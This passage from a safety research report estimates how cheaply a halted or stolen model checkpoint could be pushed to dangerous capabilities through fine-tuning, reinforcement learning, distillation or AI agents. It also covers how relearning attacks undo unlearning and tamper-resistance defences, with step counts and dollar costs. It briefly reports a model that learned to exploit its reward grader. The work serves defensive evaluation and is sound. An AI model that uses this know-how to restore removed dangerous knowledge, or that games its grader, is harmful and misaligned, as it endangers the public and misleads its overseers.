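In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of one model, OLMo-1B, on 6,000 examples of each task. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the score without fine-tuning stayed flat throughout pretraining. But later checkpoints scored higher after fine-tuning than earlier ones did, so pretraining was improving something that prompting did not reveal. Fine-tuning added nothing on tasks the model had already learned during pretraining, such as choosing the most likely ending to a short description.

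Better prompts do not seem to be a substitute for fine-tuning. On MMLU, Snell and colleagues found almost no difference in the elbow between prompts with five worked examples and prompts with none, though they did not try prompts with hundreds of examples. Prefix tuning, which trains a short artificial prompt and leaves the weights alone, did not move the elbow either. But low-rank fine-tuning, a low-compute method that trains a small set of adjustments to the weights, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did, even in its smallest version. A tester without access to the weights may therefore miss a capability that someone with access could bring out on modest hardware.

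### Light tuning before and after mid-training

*ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model with 7.4 billion weights, shows how much a short fine-tune can miss. The developers first trained the model on 4.19 trillion tokens of general material. In a second stage, which they call mid-training, they trained it on about 600 billion tokens with more reasoning, instructions and records of AI agents at work. At several points they fine-tuned a copy of the current checkpoint on the same set of examples and tested it.

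| Test, after light tuning | End of general pretraining | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.83% | 74.12% |
| HumanEval+ (short programming tasks) | 43.29% | 73.78% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 29.57% | 72.64% |
| MMLU | 44.17% | 72.63% |

If the developers had halted the run before mid-training and tested the checkpoint with this probe, they would have found that it solved about a third of the mathematics problems. They could not have inferred from this result that training on 14% more tokens, of the right kind, would double the score. By the usual formula, mid-training took about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost $46,000 at the earlier illustrative price. The developers have also published the data, so others could repeat the stage.

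The last checkpoint had three passes over the fine-tuning examples and the earlier ones had two, so the developers call the result diagnostic rather than a matched experiment. The extra pass is unlikely to account for a 38-point difference on MATH-500. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning a single checkpoint on three differently filtered versions of a fine-tuning set changed the MATH-500 score by less than 4 points and the HumanEval+ score by about 9.

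One version in that comparison, with about 2.08 million examples, has exactly the same scores as the final probe, so the "light" tuning set was probably about that size. That is hundreds of times larger than the 6,000 examples Sun and Dredze used. A large set of general examples did not make up for the missing stage of training.

The probe may also have understated what both checkpoints could do. Without tuning, the last few checkpoints of general pretraining averaged 59.5% on a sample of MMLU, compared with 44.2% after tuning. The test settings differed, but the 15-point drop suggests that the tuning concealed some knowledge. The released model scored 97.1% on MATH-500 after much longer fine-tuning and with space to reason at length, so it could do better than the 74% measured in the probe.

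The emergence law probably would not have predicted the jump. Loss is a good guide to a model's progress while the mix of training text stays the same, but mid-training changed the mix. Snell and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they compared OpenLLaMA with a second version trained on different text. Measured on the same sample of web pages, the second version began to score above chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.32, and the first at 2.23. The law is therefore a poor guide to what a stolen checkpoint could do after someone trains it on a different mix.

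*ZGCM-1* used one tuning recipe throughout. *No Second Run* (2026) used several protocols on a model with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for each token. It found that untuned scores do not rank checkpoints in the order they will have after post-training, so it judged them by their scores after adaptation. It measured how each checkpoint did after a very small fine-tune, among other tests, and estimated its ceiling as the highest score over several protocols. Tuned scores sometimes kept improving when untuned scores seemed to have stalled. A safety tester should likewise try several fine-tuning methods and keep the best result, because an attacker would do the same.

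Their results also include a larger fine-tune, on 6 billion tokens of examples with no reinforcement learning. The finished model had a higher average on four tests of agent work than several fully post-trained rivals. The 6 billion tokens equal 0.05% of the model's 11.8 trillion pretraining tokens, and one pass over them would cost about $190 at the illustrative price. The pretraining data had already included 134 billion tokens of agents' work, so the fine-tune probably drew on skills the model already had and would do less for a checkpoint without them.

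### Answer formats

Fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer as well as what to answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated these effects using ARC, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they took the answer whose text the model gave the highest probability, newer models did no better than older ones trained with the same compute. When they listed the options and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Fine-tuning all the models on multiple-choice questions removed this lead. On MMLU, scoring the text of the answers cut the newer models' lead from about 7 points to 1.

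A rise of 20 points on a multiple-choice test of virology might therefore mean only that the checkpoint has learned to pick an option. That would still be a concern, because it would imply that the checkpoint already had the knowledge and its untuned score understated it. To check, a tester can tune a second copy on harmless questions in the same format. If that copy improves as much on the virology test, the checkpoint already had the knowledge. If only the copy trained on virology improves, the training data supplied the knowledge or completed a skill the checkpoint had partly learned. Snell and colleagues do not know which of these effects explains most of the improvement from fine-tuning in their own experiments.

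Sun and Dredze found that early OLMo-1B checkpoints did well after fine-tuning only if the test questions had the same format as the fine-tuning examples, while later checkpoints could also follow a plain instruction. A checkpoint from a run halted early therefore needs a test that closely matches its fine-tuning data, or the mismatch will lower its score even if it has the capability being tested.

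### Damage from the tuning itself

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others. When Sun and Dredze tuned OLMo-1B on tasks answered with short labels, its scores on tasks that require written text fell by 61% on average. A cyberattack requires many skills, and a checkpoint tuned to spot flaws may lose some of its ability to write the program that exploits them. Mixing general examples into the tuning data should reduce the damage, and the tester should check that the checkpoint has kept its ordinary abilities before trusting a low score.

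The learning rate can also make a fine-tuning test misleading. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two OLMo-1B checkpoints, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The later checkpoint was better before instruction tuning but 2% to 3% worse after it, even with the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The paper also found that, in smaller models, a given change to the weights did more harm after longer pretraining, and higher learning rates increased the harm. A model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such drop, so the effect may not matter for large models at ordinary lengths of training.

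A tester should still search for a good learning rate at each checkpoint, because a single rate will favour some checkpoints over others. Fine-tuning a few earlier checkpoints is also useful, because the last one is not always the easiest to train to the dangerous capability, and a thief who has several can choose the easiest.

### Tasks that only resemble the danger

No developer can train a model on real attacks against hospitals and then test it on new attacks, so testers use substitutes. Most of the evidence for the method comes from tests with short answers that a program can check. APPS, the most realistic of these tests, produced a forecast that nobody can verify. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

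A substitute task can overstate or understate how close a checkpoint is to a dangerous capability. Questions about viruses may be easier than the laboratory work they stand for, so a checkpoint that answers them well after tuning might still be little help with that work. A substitute may also omit the part of the task that the checkpoint is closest to mastering. For example, tuning a checkpoint to find security flaws reveals little about whether it could learn to turn them into attacks. For a long task, the tester can tune and score the checkpoint on each step separately and then test it on the whole sequence, which also shows which step it can't yet do.

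The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more systematic way to choose substitutes, in which Zhang and colleagues looked for simpler tasks on which early scores correlate strongly with abilities that larger models show later. But confirming such a correlation requires models that already have the ability, and a developer at the frontier may have none.

A tester who has few worked solutions can train the model by reinforcement learning instead. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) does this without labelled training data. On two mathematics tests, the method brought model rankings into closer agreement, much as ordinary fine-tuning does. It is therefore a promising way to remove differences in how familiar models are with a test, but the result doesn't show that it can bring out an ability as complex as hacking.

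### What a negative result means

Sometimes every tuned copy stays at chance, even with all the data. The emergence law can't be fitted then, because there is no elbow. The checkpoint may be far from the ability, or the test may have used too few examples, the wrong learning rate or a badly chosen task. In the invented example, a checkpoint 440 examples from its elbow and one 100,000 examples away both stay at chance when tuned on 100 examples.

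The test set can also be too small. A model that succeeds at one task in ten will fail all of 20 independent tasks about 12% of the time. With 100 such tasks, the chance that it fails them all is below one in 30,000.

A negative result is therefore a lower limit on the completion cost, and it applies only to the methods that the tester tried. It should be reported with details of those attempts, for example "no success on 300 tasks after tuning eight checkpoints on up to 10,000 examples, with five learning rates and three methods". The ZGCM-1 figures show why the result can't be extended beyond what was tested. Its developers tuned on probably two million examples, and training on the next 600 billion tokens still doubled the mathematics score.

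The developer can check how reliable a negative result is by running the same procedure on an older model that did acquire the ability. Suppose that model first succeeded after 8 trillion tokens. If its checkpoints at 6 and 7 trillion also stay at chance after fine-tuning, the procedure missed an ability that was about to appear, so the same result on the new checkpoint is little evidence that it is safe.

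## Estimating what reinforcement learning and other later training would add

Besides fine-tuning on worked examples, most developers put a pretrained model through reinforcement learning, which can cost a few per cent as much as pretraining and still raise some scores severalfold. A checkpoint stopped at the end of pretraining may therefore need only one more inexpensive stage of training to score much higher.

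### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published costs and scores for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or $5.3 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour. The company then produced R1-Zero by running reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no worked solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this run took 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000, which is less than 4% of the pretraining cost.

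The AIME is a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. The model's score on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also built a more polished model, R1, from the same base with several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it scored 79.8%. The two models together cost $294,000, excluding salaries and the trial runs that DeepSeek first made on a smaller model.

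Some of the rise from 15.6% probably came from turning a text predictor into a model that answers questions. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, is a fairer comparison because it came from the same base with only 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
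| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic problems whose answers a program could check, and the model improved most on tests of that sort. It barely improved at repairing software. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each attempt took a long time to evaluate. What reinforcement learning would add to a checkpoint therefore differs for each ability, depending on whether anyone can grade attempts quickly.

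For the earlier example of a run with $10 million of pretraining, the same share would be about $380,000. But DeepSeek's ratio comes from one project in early 2025, and a developer today might spend a much larger share.

### How the training learns from attempts

For each question, DeepSeek's method has the model write 16 answers. A program gives each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct, and the method turns the reward into an advantage:

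A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, none has an advantage over the others, and the model learns nothing about how to solve it.

If the model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 81% when p is one in ten, but only 1.6% when p is one in a thousand. R1-Zero's training lasted 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. If every problem had been one the model could solve once in a million attempts, the whole run would have produced about five successes.

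The success rate before further training is therefore one of the most useful things to know about a stopped checkpoint, even when it is far too low to show up in an ordinary test.

### Does reinforcement learning draw out ability or create it?

Researchers often study this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts. On this view, the base model could already find the solutions, and training made it find them on the first attempt.

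Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Substitutions at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of it.

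The base model could evidently write almost all of a good solution. But each borrowed token changed everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the answers became nearly twice as long. Zhang and colleagues also tried favouring the answers to which the base model assigned the highest probability, but this gave no consistent gain on AIME. Someone with only the base model would still have to discover which few token choices to change.

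Experiments with very little training data support the same view. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem raised a small Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. A model can't learn that much mathematics from one problem, so it must already have had most of the ability. The result may not carry over to other models. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that even random rewards substantially improved Qwen mathematics models, but mostly did not improve other model families.

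The case for new ability rests on how errors multiply over many steps, as in the earlier 500-step task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give a five-step example in which raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% raises success on the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%. They trained models only on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The models solved chains they could not solve before, and the product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the whole chain well.

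*ProRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. The trained model reportedly solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models they had trained from scratch to play chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

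Much of the disagreement is about how often a model must succeed at a problem to count as able to solve it. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail. A model that succeeds 0.24% of the time would fail all 128 about 73% of the time, yet 2,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. If later training made that model reliable, one researcher would say it had gained a new ability, and another would say an existing ability had become reliable. The success rate before that training matters for completion cost under either description.

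The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that precedes it. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion weights and applied reinforcement learning at several points during pretraining. Applied directly to the base model, it raised the success rate both on a single attempt and within 32 attempts. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered it within 32. Some of the evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model may therefore reflect the earlier fine-tuning.

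Bansal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score from about 2% to 18% when applied after only 4 billion of the planned 50 billion pretraining tokens. The method was unreliable at that stage, and some runs started before 10 billion tokens did not improve at all. Still, a developer who had stopped pretraining at 8% and relied on the 2% score would have greatly underestimated what the checkpoint could do after reinforcement learning.

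### What each answer implies for completion cost

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. Qu proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step when given the others. Different combinations of these two results have different consequences for anyone trying to finish a stopped checkpoint.

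| State of the checkpoint | What training has to add | What someone would need |
|---|---|---|
| Occasionally solves the whole task | Reliability | Suitable problems, a grader and computing |
| Can do every step but never the whole task | The ability to combine the steps | Some worked combinations, easier versions of the task or credit for partial success, then reinforcement learning |
| Cannot do some of the steps | The missing skills | New training data or a better model to imitate, then reinforcement learning |

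Qu tested the difference between the first two states on artificial tasks with three small models. Some checkpoints performed every step reliably but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of examples that combined the steps was enough for them to start improving. A hacking model that can find flaws and write attacks, but never does both in one attempt, might need only a few such examples.

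Missing skills are harder to add through later training, but small amounts of earlier exposure can make a large difference. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning failed in settings almost absent from pretraining, but worked when those settings made up about 1% of it. Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to pretraining increased the later gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did. A developer should therefore check what material on the dangerous subject was in a halted run's training data, as well as how far the run got.

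To find out which state a checkpoint is in, a tester can sample many attempts at the whole task and test each step separately. Even if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 failures it could still be 0.03%, and at that rate a run as long as R1-Zero's would produce about 1,600 successes to learn from. R1-Zero's training cost about four cents per answer, including the updates to the weights, so making 10,000 attempts with a similar model instead of 100 should add less than $400 to the cost of testing.

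Qu also recommends reading a sample of the successful answers, since a model can guess a short answer without solving the problem. This check matters less for hacking, because a working attack is hard to produce by luck.

A short trial run gives more direct evidence. Shen and colleagues found that, within the range they tested, the score rose by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute:

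R(C) = R₀ + B × log₁₀(C / C₀),

where R₀ is the score after C₀ of compute and B is the gain per tenfold increase. Suppose a checkpoint scores 10% after $1,000 of training and 16% after $10,000. B is then 6 points, and the formula predicts 22% after $100,000 and 28% after $1 million. These figures are invented, and the formula is only a local approximation to an S-shaped curve, so a tester should be wary of extending it that far. A change of settings can also break the trend. R1-Zero's score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its answers.

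A tester can also learn from an earlier post-training run on another copy of the same base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared independent reinforcement learning runs on two base models and found that runs on the same model tended to fix the same problems. Gains in one existing run correlated with gains in a new run at 0.52 on one base model and 0.34 on the other, compared with at most 0.36 and 0.17 for measurements of the base model alone. These moderate correlations can help a tester choose which dangerous tasks to examine first, but they are too weak to rule any out.

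### Compute-equivalent gain

A developer who limits training by compute needs some way to express what later improvements are worth in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed one, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
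2. Measure the score of the same model with the improvement added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On several tests it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, though the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

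Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They made similar estimates from published results, of which these are a selection:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
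| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If a developer halts a run at a tenth of its planned compute and someone then adds an improvement with a gain of 20 on a task, the checkpoint would match an unimproved model trained with twice the planned compute on that task.

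That calculation assumes that a gain measured on one model applies to models of other sizes, which is not always true. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, usually helps larger models more. Expressing gains as multiples of compute can also mislead. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 means that more pretraining is a very inefficient way to teach a model to follow instructions, not that the tuned model resembles one trained with 3,900 times the compute. If reinforcement learning teaches something that ordinary text would hardly ever teach, C′ may have no meaningful value.

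Later work has mostly measured the effect on the overall pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared models that reason at length before answering with those that do not. On three of four measures, the best fit to the data was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can grade the answers. Developers were also letting models use more computing on each answer during the same months, so the acceleration cannot all be attributed to reinforcement learning.

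The gain from later training has to be measured on the dangerous ability itself, because a broad index can hide a large gain in one ability. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, R1 scores 139.3 and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 136.5, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. This V3 is newer than the one in the table above, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of later training. Even so, nobody could have inferred from such a small difference that R1 had doubled the original V3's score on AIME.

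### When an earlier checkpoint is the better start

Models with more pretraining usually perform better after later training, but not always. In the OLMo-1B experiments by Springer and colleagues, a checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did no better after instruction tuning than one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

The learning rate may explain part of this. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining leaves a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so fine-tuning makes it forget more. This fits the earlier finding that models without a cooldown did better after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger weight decay during pretraining also improved scores after fine-tuning.

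These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on models with about 1 billion weights. The evidence on reinforcement learning mostly points the other way. Shen and colleagues found that checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster and reached higher scores in both chess and mathematics. However, *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work linking poor results to overtrained checkpoints whose outputs had become too alike. That would fit how reinforcement learning works, since it has no better answer to reinforce when a model produces 16 nearly identical wrong ones.

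Neighbouring checkpoints can also differ for no obvious reason. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave checkpoints of OLMo3-32B simple arithmetic questions after examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, when the model continued the sequence instead, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned two checkpoints on mathematics, one that had done well on such tests and a later one that had done badly. After fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint, from 4.5 trillion tokens, scored 36.3% on GPQA's science questions, and the later one, from 4.9 trillion, scored 29.8%.

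The differences in these experiments are mostly between 2 and 7 points, far smaller than DeepSeek's gain from reinforcement learning. A tester with a limited budget should therefore try several kinds of later training on the last checkpoint before trying one kind on many checkpoints. If the results come close to the capability threshold, a few points could determine whether the model crosses it, so the earlier checkpoints are worth testing too.

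### What an outsider can do

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, reinforcement learning needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computing power. An outsider can rent the computing power, and in mathematics the questions and ways to check answers are freely available. Zhang and colleagues trained another developer's model on a public set of problems with public training software, raising its MATH-500 score from 71% to 84% without that developer's data or graders.

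Hacking is harder to practise, because someone has to build realistic targets, but a program can check whether an attack worked. Reliably checking work with pathogens may require a laboratory and weeks of waiting. An outsider could train a model to answer written questions about such work, but would have little assurance that the answers were right.

Even experienced teams get reinforcement learning wrong. DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller models did not meaningfully improve performance on AIME, as the models' answers grew longer and became repetitive. When DeepSeek used another model to grade helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit the grader. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from a model with 30 billion weights after 1, 8 and 16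 passes over a fine-tuning set. The runs that started after 1 and 16 passes both collapsed, although the model scored best after 16, so a newcomer who chose the starting version by its score would have picked one that failed.

Developers can avoid repeating such mistakes by following published recipes, and they can avoid reinforcement learning altogether by training a model to imitate a more capable one. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 800,000 examples produced with R1, and the fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the same base model reached only 47.0%. Assuming the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, three passes over them would cost about $4,000 at the earlier illustrative price. Imitation requires access to a model that already has the ability, so the first developer to approach a threshold is protected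 from it for a while. Once a rival releases a more capable model, completing the old checkpoint could suddenly become much cheaper.

AI agents can do some of the remaining work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents a base model, one H100 chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a chosen test. The best agent averaged about 23%, compared with about 51% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers, who had used far more computing time. Agents have improved considerably since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

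Agents should help most where the whole job is done on computers. They can write the training program, try different learning rates, notice when a run is collapsing and build practice targets for hacking. They cannot supply the results of lab experiments that nobody has done. The need for skill will therefore probably weaken as a barrier sooner for hacking than for biology.

To test whether AI agents can bring out the dangerous capability, a developer can give its best agents a copy of the checkpoint, a fixed budget and only public data, inside a secure environment. If they succeed for $20,000, the developer should no longer assume a team of specialists when estimating the cost of completion. If they fail, the trial is worth repeating when better agents are available.

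## Comparing stopped checkpoints with models whose dangerous knowledge was removed or never taught

As well as testing a stopped checkpoint directly, a developer could look at relearning experiments on models whose dangerous knowledge was suppressed, and at the smaller number of experiments on models trained on filtered data. If stopped checkpoints behave like either kind of model, those results give a rough estimate, without new experiments, of how much more training a checkpoint would need to gain the dangerous capability.

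### How a relearning experiment works

To make a model unlearn a subject, researchers choose two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject, and the retain set covers what the model should still know. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, reverses ordinary training so that the model assigns lower probability to the forget set. Another common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a random pattern while holding it steady on the retain set.

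Once the model's score on the subject has fallen to near chance, the researchers fine-tune it on related text and count the steps or tokens until the score recovers. Tokens are the safer unit for comparing experiments because the amount of text per step varies between them.

Most of these experiments use WMDP, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy measure of knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

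If the fine-tuning text contains the answers to the test, a rising score could mean that the model has learned them again. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* by dividing the facts into two groups with as little overlap as possible, unlearning both, fine-tuning on the larger group and testing on the smaller one. Any rise then comes from knowledge that was still in the weights. An 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 57.6% on the hacking questions before unlearning, 28.7% after RMU and 54.6% after relearning, so it regained about nine-tenths of the lost score.

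A model can also seem to resist relearning because unlearning has badly damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 checkpoints and separated real resistance from collapse by checking whether the model's handling of unrelated material had changed. Testers can also overestimate resistance if they use weak fine-tuning data. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), models recovered much more when the attacker had the forgotten text itself than when the attacker had only indirect substitutes.

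### Knowledge that someone tried to remove

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work and found that a few dozen fine-tuning steps have consistently undone the leading methods. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best ones hold for only several hundred steps. On a model with 8 billion weights, 300 steps of about 30,000 tokens each would cost less than $1 at the earlier illustrative price.

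Defences can look stronger than they are when testers use only one learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defences at a range of rates and counted the training steps until the model scored 60% on WMDP's biology questions. With TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, the model scored only 31% after 510 steps at the lowest rate but passed 60% after about 66 steps at the highest. None of the ten defences prevented recovery across the whole range.

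Some of that rise was probably ordinary learning. A Llama model with nothing removed started at 48% and also needed fine-tuning to reach 60%, though only about 10 steps at the highest rate.

Rosati and colleagues explain the failures with the mathematics of how fast training can go. In the simplest case, where the loss surface is shaped like a bowl, the best method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to finish in about

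steps ≈ d × √(2L / ε).

Here d is the distance from the present weights to weights that do the task, L is the greatest curvature of the loss surface, and ε is the error the attacker will tolerate. High curvature forces an attacker to take small training steps. A defender can therefore try to increase d or L, or leave the model in a dead end from which training cannot escape. Rosati and colleagues argue that such dead ends are rare and very hard to find. They also argue that d is small for any pretrained model, because pretraining has already brought the weights close to what most tasks need.

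The remaining factor is curvature, and the same paper introduces a defence that raises it without changing the model's outputs. At strong enough settings, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the model before it regained the knowledge. But Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who understands such a defence can undo it by enlarging the model. If the defender raises the quantity that controls curvature to M, an attacker who makes the model k times larger can reduce that quantity to the k-th root of M. For example, doubling the model's size reduces 10,000 to 100, and quadrupling it reduces 10,000 to 10. The proof covers only defences that work through curvature, so it does not apply to a model that is far from the ability.

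Xiao and colleagues offer a more specific reason why removed knowledge returns so quickly. A model's internal activity varies strongly along a few directions, which many topics share, and weakly along many others. Unlearning mostly changes the strong directions. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction is

1 − exp(−c × v × T),

where v is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c × v is 0.1, 30 steps reverse 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of that variance, the same 30 steps reverse only 3%.

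They built a method that concentrates on the weak directions. Combined with two earlier techniques, it cut the hacking score to 25.9% with almost no loss of general knowledge. Relearning raised the score only to 31.6%, recovering about a fifth of what was lost, compared with nine-tenths for RMU. The survey's finding about outside tests is a reason to wait for other researchers to attack the method before relying on it.

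The model's owner is in a better position than someone defending a published file. The method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) also weakens under fine-tuning, but the owner can apply the same correction again afterwards with little compute, whereas a thief would have no reason to do so.

### Knowledge the model never learned

Data filtering has a better record. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the most strictly filtered model, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of terms used in dangerous areas of biology, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored at chance on WMDP's biology questions when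 they had to judge each answer's text without seeing the list of options.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 documents about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training.

The experiment used small models with no training in following instructions, and it tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are a weak substitute for laboratory work. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the biology questions, so even a full recovery would have restored little ability. Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding another defence helped, but none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the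 information.

Fine-tuning a model for 10,000 steps would also cost an attacker little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run would cost about $50 if the attacker already has the documents. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap and suggest that the main obstacle is getting the documents. WMDP's data and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than these harmless substitutes.

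In the learning-rate comparison by Rosati and colleagues, the highest rate brought the strictly filtered model to 60% in about 126 steps, which makes even the step count look less secure. That is still more steps than any unlearned model needed in the part of their results described above. The test also differs from the original one, because 60% is above the unfiltered model's score before any tuning. An attack that takes a model past that score teaches it something about the questions as well as restoring what the filter took away.

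### What the 7,000-fold figure measures

Filtering whole documents throws out harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. In the stricter version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and never trained the model to predict it.

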